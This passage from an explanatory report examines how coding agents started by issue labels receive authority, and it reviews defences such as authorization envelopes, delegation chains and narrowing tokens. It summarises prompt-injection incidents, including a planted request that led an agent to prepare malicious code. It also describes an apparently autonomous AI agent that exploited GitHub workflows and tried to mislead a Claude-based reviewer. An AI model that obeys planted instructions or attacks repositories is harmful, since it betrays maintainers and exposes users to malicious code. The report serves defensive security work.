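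This demonstration included no count of failed attempts, so it gives no success rate. But it shows that the model's refusals and GitHub's scanner could both fail on the same request. Microsoft still recommends telling the model which text is untrusted, but only as an extra layer that blocks simple attacks and makes the agent more predictable.

Microsoft began this work after seeing planted instructions in public repositories that used AI tools from several vendors. In one, a copy of a large documentation project, anyone could open an issue and start an agent that could read files and open pull requests. Someone filed what looked like a request for diagnostic telemetry, and the agent prepared a pull request containing hidden malicious code. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to rehearse. The code would have reached the documentation's readers only if a person or another program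 had merged it.

That case is harder for a model than most benchmark cases. In a benchmark, the planted task competes with a legitimate one, and the model can notice that the two don't fit together. Here the malicious request was the whole ticket. In their survey, Zhou and Zhang classify Task Shield, a defence that checks whether an action contributes to the user's task, as a test of relevance, which doesn't establish that anyone granted authority. Adding the telemetry was relevant because the ticket asked for it.

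Zhou and Zhang also want evaluations to examine both what the agent did and which unauthorised effects remain possible. An agent that refuses a planted request in every test run may still hold a publishing key, in which case the project depends on the agent refusing the next request too.

### The same text from a different author

None of these tests kept a ticket's text fixed and changed only its author, the author's role or its label. They measure whether a model can recognise a suspicious instruction. People who run a project with a trigger field also need to know whether the model would treat "update the release script" differently depending on whether it came from Aisha or Lena.

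CodeAnt's test of Claude Code Action came closest, because it varied whose label event set the cut-off time for comments. But the action's filter kept or removed the late comment before Claude received any input, so the test shows how the software around the model behaves.

A direct test would give a model pairs of tickets with identical text but different verified authors. It would also need tickets in which a stranger claims to be a maintainer, because a model that responds to the author's role might also respond to a false claim about it. Refusal wouldn't always be the right answer, since a model that rejected every request from Lena would do well on security but leave her export broken.

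Until someone publishes such results, a project has no measurements to justify letting the model decide whether a requester has enough authority. Ordinary code can look up the requester's role before the run starts, and a developer can test that code with a few accounts.

### Scans of public workflows

Unlike case reports, scans can use a sample of repositories chosen before anyone knew which ones were faulty. The largest published studies predate the widespread use of coding agents, but they cover the same kind of workflow that now starts those agents.

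*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan, Zachariah and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories. It found that 99.8% of the workflows had permission to write to the repository, whether or not the job needed it. A pull request could start 23.7% of the workflows and have them use the repository's code. The 99.8% figure mostly reflects GitHub's default at the time. GitHub made read-only permission the default for new repositories in February 2023, so the share should have fallen since.

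Muralee, Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2023) used a tool called *ARGUS* to look for a narrower fault, in which text that an outsider can write, such as an issue's title, can end up in a command. The tool traces such text through a workflow. They scanned 2,778,483 workflows and found serious faults of this kind in 4,307, or about one in 645.

The two studies' shares of 99.8%, 23.7% and 0.16% differ because they counted different things. Excess permission is a weakness only if somebody can misuse the workflow run, whereas a path from an issue's title to a command is close to a working attack. A single figure for "vulnerable workflows" is therefore unclear unless the fault is named. None of these figures measures the share of repositories that let a label start an agent without checking who applied it.

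Reports on AI workflows have so far been less systematic. In December 2025, Aikido Security's *PromptPwnd* described workflows that passed outsiders' text to AI agents with access to powerful tools, and reported that at least five Fortune 500 companies had them. Microsoft reports attempts across several vendors' tools but doesn't say how many repositories it examined. Both reports show that weak gates exist outside laboratories, but neither gives the total needed to work out how common they are.

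Weak label and actor checks would be hard to count even with a good sample. A scanner that reads workflow files can find jobs that start on a label and have no visible check on the actor, but reporting all of them as faults would be wrong. The action a job calls may check the actor itself, as Claude Code Action does, or GitHub's execution protections may stop the run before it begins.

The scanner would miss other faults. The flaw that let any GitHub App start Claude was in the action's code, so workflow files that used the action looked normal. A scan of files won't find Copilot's automations either, because GitHub stores them elsewhere. A label's risk also depends on who has the triage role and which bots can edit issues, and outsiders usually can't see either. A reliable count would need cooperation from project owners, or from GitHub, which has the settings as well as the files.

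### HackerBot-Claw

Attackers can search for weak workflows without knowing how common they are. In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw searched public repositories for about a week, looking for workflows it could exploit, and opened pull requests against some of those repositories. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on a Claude model. According to the security company StepSecurity, it got its own code to run in at least four projects. Its targets included Microsoft and Datadog repositories and Trivy, a widely used security scanner.

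The attacker may well have been an AI agent, but its successful intrusions used ordinary workflow faults that researchers had been describing for years, such as running an outsider's code with too much access or inserting an outsider's text into a script. In the same campaign, the attacker tried and failed to mislead a Claude-based code reviewer. Small projects can no longer assume that nobody will bother to read their workflow files.

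Automated search was limited in finding new faults. Microsoft's researchers first had a frontier model examine Claude Code Action from the outside for an hour, and it found nothing useful. They found the flaw after giving a model the code and directing its work. Known patterns are much easier to search for, which is a good reason to fix them first.

### Comparing the results with the incidents

Nasr and colleagues found in controlled tests that attackers who keep trying can get past defenses. The incident reports fit this pattern. Noma reworded its attack in the GitLost demonstration, and RyotaK repeatedly found ways around Anthropic's fixes.

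Some of the faults that scans look for have also caused real incidents. ARGUS, for example, checks for the kind of fault that led to the malicious release of elementary-data. Scans and model tests provide much less evidence about work that changes after approval. A scanner can recognise a label gate that fetches code by branch name, but a benchmark that gives the agent one fixed document can't show what happens when somebody edits an issue between the assignment and the run.

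Multiplying the share of weak workflows by a model's attack success rate does not give a valid estimate of risk, because the two numbers come from different populations. The scans mostly cover workflows without any AI, while the benchmarks mostly cover agents that handle email and web pages. Attackers also choose their targets, so a fault in even one workflow out of 645 can affect many people if that workflow publishes a popular package.

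## Proposals to grant authority explicitly, apart from the ticket

In an unguarded tracker, the "fix" label both describes the work Marek wants and authorizes the agent to do it. Several designs from 2026 separate these functions. The ticket describes the request, and a separate record, the grant, specifies what the agent may do in response. A program outside the model checks each action against the grant, so the project doesn't have to rely on the model to judge whose requests carry authority.

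### An envelope for Lena's bug report

A ticket makes a poor grant because it usually states only a goal, such as "Triage these tickets," an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026). The agent has to work out which operations the goal involves, and no program can check an operation against a goal that vague. The paper calls the missing piece an authorization envelope, a structured record that limits one task's operations, objects, recipients, time window and depth of delegation, meaning the number of times the work may pass from one agent to another. The idea extends capabilities and task-based authorization to a program that chooses its own steps.

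Suppose Aisha, who has write access, reads Lena's report about the missing row and grants this envelope:

| Part of the envelope | What Aisha grants |
|---|---|
| Operations | Read code, run tests, push to one new branch, open one draft pull request |
| Objects | The whole invoice repository for reading, but only the export code and its tests for changes |
| Recipients | The project's own pull request page |
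| Time window | Two hours |
| Depth of delegation | One hand-over, to a testing agent |

The agent, or another agent working for it, might then try any of these actions:

| Later action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Change the export code so that the last row appears | Permitted | The operation and the object are both in the envelope |
| Ask the testing agent to run the tests | Permitted | This is the first hand-over |
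| Pass some of the tests from the testing agent to a third agent | Refused | This would be a second hand-over |
| Edit the release script because a line in Lena's report asks for it | Refused | The script is outside the code that the agent may change |
| Send a sample invoice to an outside debugging service | Refused | The service is not a permitted recipient |
| Add the "fix" label to another issue | Refused | Labelling is not a permitted operation |
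| Push a correction the next morning, after Tomás's review | Refused | The two hours are over |

None of these decisions depends on how convincing Lena's report is. The last refusal blocks useful work, so Aisha would have to renew the grant. The envelope also permits a bad or even malicious change, as long as it stays within the export code and its tests, so Tomás still has to review the result.

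Surapani and colleagues describe a similar refusal in a made-up example of a calendar assistant. A user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a planted request to send salary information to an outside address. The check refuses both the salary lookup and the email because the envelope covers only reading the calendar, so it doesn't have to detect that the request is an attack. Afterwards the user can confirm the refusal, approve the action once or narrow the grant. The example comes from a review of 89 sources, and Surapani and colleagues did not build or test anything themselves.

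### Enforcing the grant outside the model

The check works only if it has enough information about the task and can stop the action. A program that manages the agent, such as Symphony, can identify the ticket the agent is working on, but the agent may be able to reach GitHub without going through that program. GitHub receives every push but may be unable to link a push to the ticket that led to it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in several places.

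Some of the limits can also be lost when software turns the grant into a token. OAuth is the usual standard for letting one program use a person's account on another service. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that an OAuth scope can permit transfers in general but can't restrict that permission to a transfer of $100 to Bob. A newer extension can include such details, but each call then needs its own permission, so every step has to be confirmed again.

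Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a condition, α(*E*) ⊆ *P*. *E* is everything the tokens and checks allow in practice, α translates those effects into the terms of the approved policy, and *P* is what the policy permits. Suppose the agent's token lets it write anywhere in the invoice repository. The token is valid, but the condition fails unless another check compares the changed files with Aisha's envelope.

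Some experimental evidence supports enforcing the rule outside the model. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested browser agents against planted text on a local server, under the rule that only the user's task can authorise access. When the researchers only told one model the rule, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded, but none of 70 did when the service enforced it. Every control run whose task named the action also went through. Naming the action in advance is harder with bug tickets, which rarely list every file that a fix will touch.

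*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compared four kinds of credential for agents:

- a broad token with no limits on actions or resources;
- a token limited to the actions and resources for one task;
- a token that also requires proof that its user holds a secret key;
- a setup in which a separate policy program decides on each request.

The researchers supplied the permitted actions and resources for each task, and the model could not extend them. The token with the secret key passed all eight planned checks, which included attempts to exceed its permissions and to use a stolen copy. The researchers say these checks test the implementation and don't show that a system can understand what somebody intended. Someone still has to list the right actions and resources for each task.

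### Tracing an agent's power back to a person

Even a well-written envelope is of little use if its author didn't have the power to grant it. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), published in June by researchers at Huawei, proposes a framework that verifies this power as part of every check. It uses relationship-based access control, in which permissions follow from recorded relations. For example, someone may edit a file because they belong to the team that owns its folder. The framework adds agents, their current sessions and the delegations between people and agents to these records.

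For a permission *r* over an object *o*, the rule is roughly:

*allowed*(*r*, *o*) = *people*(*r*, *o*) ∪ (*active*(*o*) ∩ *delegated*(*r*, *o*))

The *people* group contains those who already have the permission under the organisation's existing rules. *Active* agents have a current session in the part of the organisation that the object belongs to. *Delegated* agents are at the end of an unbroken chain of valid delegations from someone in the people group. An agent must be both active and delegated to have access, so removing either its session or its delegation ends that access.

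If Aisha delegates to a coding agent with a session in the invoice project, the agent can edit the code. Marek's delegation doesn't give the agent that power, because the chain then starts with someone who can't edit the code. Ibrahim and Li also allow delegations that cover only some resources, expire, apply only under certain conditions, limit further delegation, or need approval from several people, which is a form of separation of duty.

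The main example is a team of coding agents. Alice delegates to a planning agent, which permits one agent to read documents and another to change the repository. If a document contains a planted instruction to push code, the reading agent doesn't have permission to carry it out. A project with a single coding agent gets less protection, because the agent that reads Lena's report can also write code.

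Ibrahim and Li proved that adding agents leaves people's existing permissions unchanged, and that whenever an agent gets access, a valid chain of delegations links it to a person who has the permission. But the proof doesn't establish that this person asked for the current task. If Aisha and Marek use the same agent in the same project, the rule as written could allow a request from Marek because Aisha's delegation is still active, which is the confused deputy problem again. Giving each run its own agent identity would avoid this, as long as each identity gets only the delegation for its own task.

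Ibrahim and Li tested performance on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. They ran 1,000 operations in each of 13 scenarios, with up to about 786,000 recorded relations. In the runs with agents, a fifth of the operations added new delegations and sessions. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds in every scenario. The mean check time was up to 2.2 times that of the same system without agents, because some checks in the larger scenarios were slow. This delay is tiny for an agent that works for several minutes on a bug. No live agents or users took part, so the test gives little evidence about whether people would write sensible delegations.

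### Narrower permissions at each hand-over

A chain of delegation can start with the right person and still give the last agent too much power. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, February 2026) proposes that an agent handing on part of its task should pass on only the permissions that part needs. The coding agent would receive no more than Aisha grants, and the testing agent no more than the coding agent receives. The testing agent could read the code and run the tests but not push changes. If somebody misled it, the damage would be limited to what those permissions allow.

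The three Google DeepMind researchers also propose meta-permissions, which govern the permissions that an agent may grant to others. An agent may be competent to change code but unable to judge which other agents should have that power. Aisha could therefore let the coding agent grant "run tests" but not "change code", even though it has both permissions. An outside verifier could check a proposed hand-over before it takes effect.

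Meta-permissions would also suit the agent that sorts incoming issues. If the project treated the "fix" label as a grant, the sorting agent would need a meta-permission to apply it. The agent could still apply other labels without one.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest tokens that each holder can restrict further before passing them on. In their example, a token allows an agent to read one project folder and nothing else. The tokens use existing cryptographic designs called Macaroons and Biscuits, which prevent a later holder from removing a restriction. They present the tokens as illustrations and report no test of them.

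Most current systems don't narrow permissions in this way. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), existing token standards can record a chain of delegations, but they don't give the infrastructure a narrower scope that it can compute and enforce at each step. For example, a log can correctly show that Aisha's request passed through two agents even if both had all of her permissions. Surapani and colleagues also found no way to narrow permissions between agents in the three arrangements they assessed, including Amazon's Bedrock Agents.

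Narrowing each agent's permissions doesn't keep their combined actions within the overall limit. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows the purchase of one item, and the agent delegates to two others that may each buy one. Neither exceeds its own limit, but together they buy two. Similarly, if the work passed to two agents, each could open a pull request despite Aisha's limit of one. To prevent this, the system would need to keep a shared count and reserve the pull request for one agent before either could open it.

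### Permissions that change while the agent works

A grant can also become wrong later. Aisha may close the ticket, or the project may switch the agent to a model nobody has tested on its code. A time limit helps, but a two-hour token can remain valid long after a ten-minute task ends.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend checking permissions throughout the task and cancelling every token in the chain if an agent behaves suspiciously. Shajari (2026) proposes a more detailed version in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*. A person sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, and the system calculates how much of that authority the current evidence supports. The evidence must be valid and applicable. After the agent's model is replaced, for example, a test report on the old model may still be accurate but no longer apply. The agent's authority might then shrink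 to reading code and proposing changes in writing until somebody tests the new model. A good result could restore its authority, but never above the ceiling.

Each change in the agent's authority gets a new number, which Shajari calls an epoch. In his example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under epoch 41, but the order waits in a queue. The agent's trading limit then shrinks, which starts epoch 42, so the system refuses the queued order and requires a new approval. The epoch protects against changes in what the agent may do, unlike binding an approval to an exact version of code, which protects against changes in the work.

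Shajari built a prototype and tested it in simulated trading. The tests covered reducing and restoring authority, ignoring changes that shouldn't affect it, and refusing outdated orders before they reached the simulated broker. They show that the design works in that program, but Shajari doesn't claim that it prevents harm in other fields and didn't evaluate the stronger protections for changes that arrive just as an action takes effect.

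Withdrawing authority also can't undo what the agent has already done. Zhou and Zhang point out that revocation can block the next read but can't take back information someone has already received. If a request has already reached another service, only that service can cancel it. Aisha could stop the agent's next push, but she couldn't retrieve a customer's invoice that the agent had already sent to an outside company.

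### The case for leaving authority in the tracker

Many teams would have good reasons to reject these proposals. People already know how to assign an issue, and the tracker records who did it and when. Linear's delegate field also keeps a responsible person's name beside the agent's. A separate grant is another record to maintain, and it can conflict with the ticket. In a small team whose members can all change the code, a separate grant may add very little.

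Extra approvals also take human attention, which OpenAI's Symphony team found to be its bottleneck. If Aisha has to confirm thirty envelopes a day, the agents will spend much of their time waiting for her, and she may stop reading the envelopes. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who get too many requests approve them by habit. Surapani and colleagues add that frequent requests lead people to give broad, lasting permission to stop the interruptions. If the official route is too tedious, developers will run agents outside it, and the organisation will have no record of them.

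These are serious objections to asking for approval at every step, but they don't make a label a good way to grant authority. The tracker's history shows that Marek added "fix" at ten o'clock, but not whether he could authorise a code change or whether the change was meant to include the release script.

Aisha also doesn't have to fill in a second form. A program could draft the envelope from the ticket and show it on the same page for her to correct and confirm. Someone who holds the authority has to confirm it, so Marek could prepare the draft but not approve it. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the approver the exact operation, its target, the data involved and the sources that influenced the request. The approver should also have better choices than yes or no, such as approving once or narrowing the scope. Aisha would then see that the release script was in the draft because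 of a line Lena wrote.

A project can require fewer confirmations by matching the check to the risk. Surapani and colleagues would let agents do low-risk reading with narrow tokens and a log, use automatic checks for medium-risk actions, and ask a person again before deployments, payments, deletions, permission changes or messages to outsiders. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold and grouping related actions into one request.

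They also describe authorising a manager's task list in advance, within a fixed set of actions. Similarly, Aisha could give standing approval for runs on ordinary export bugs that change only the export code and its tests and end with a draft pull request. Marek's label would then start a run within those limits, without a new approval each time. Marek would keep the convenience of the label, and the authority would visibly come from Aisha. For routine work, this seems better than either an unlimited label or a confirmation for every ticket.

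It is still unclear whether people would read the envelopes carefully. Surapani and colleagues say the right number of approvals is an open research question. A useful experiment would be to add an unnecessary permission to some drafts and measure how often maintainers removed it and how long they took.

### When a model chooses the scope

Writing out the permissions for every task by hand would be slow, so several proposals use software to work them out from the task. Zhou and Zhang describe a system by El Helou and colleagues that issues tokens with the permissions whose meaning best matches the task. Another system, CAPMAS, combines this kind of matching with tokens whose permissions later agents can only narrow. *Beyond OAuth* derives permissions from a task described in ordinary language, then applies a fixed, predictable check while the agent works. According to Surapani and colleagues,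 this gives narrower permissions than ordinary OAuth consent.

The cryptography protects whatever scope the model chose, even if the choice was wrong. If the model includes the release script because Lena's report mentions it, the token will allow changes to it. Matching also checks only whether access is relevant, not whether it is authorized.

Surapani and colleagues call this a circularity, because the model that needs limits helps to write them. A planted instruction could widen the grant before the agent starts, and every later action would then pass the check. Using a separate model to choose the scope would help if the coding agent were at fault, but that model would also have to read Lena's report to learn what is broken, so an instruction planted there could reach it too.

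Surapani and colleagues discuss three remedies, none of which yet comes with formal guarantees:

- **A person confirms the scope.** This breaks the circle if the person understands the draft and has the authority to approve it, but it takes their time.
- **The model chooses from approved templates.** For example, it could select the envelope for export bugs but couldn't add the release script to it. Unusual tasks would still need a person.
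- **Researchers develop formal rules for translating ordinary language into permissions.** A program could then prove that a scope follows from the task's wording. For a ticket, it would also need to know whose wording counts.

Even an honest model may not know the right scope at the start. The fault might be in the export code or in a date library the whole program uses. Different solutions need different permissions. An agent could reproduce Lena's problem with an invented invoice on its own machine, or upload a real one to an outside service. Zhou and Zhang recommend looking first for a good enough plan that needs no authority beyond what the agent already has. In their notation, the agent chooses a plan π from Π*q*(*g*), the plans that achieve goal *g* to quality *q*, such that *A*(π) ⊆ *G*, where *A*(π) is the authority the plan needs and *G* is the authority the agent has.

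They also suggest granting access in stages. Aisha could first let the agent read the code and find the cause. If the fault turned out to be in the date library, the agent would ask to change that file and explain why. She could then judge a specific request instead of guessing in advance what access the agent would need. A stranger's report could still influence the agent's explanation, so she would have to check that explanation against the code.

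A strict scope reduces what a misled agent can do but blocks more legitimate work. Surapani and colleagues complain that studies almost always leave out the blocked work. Tests of scopes chosen by a model need to report both unauthorised actions and wrongly refused actions on the same tasks. Tickets would be a hard test, because a real fix and a planted request can both lead the agent to ask for one more file.
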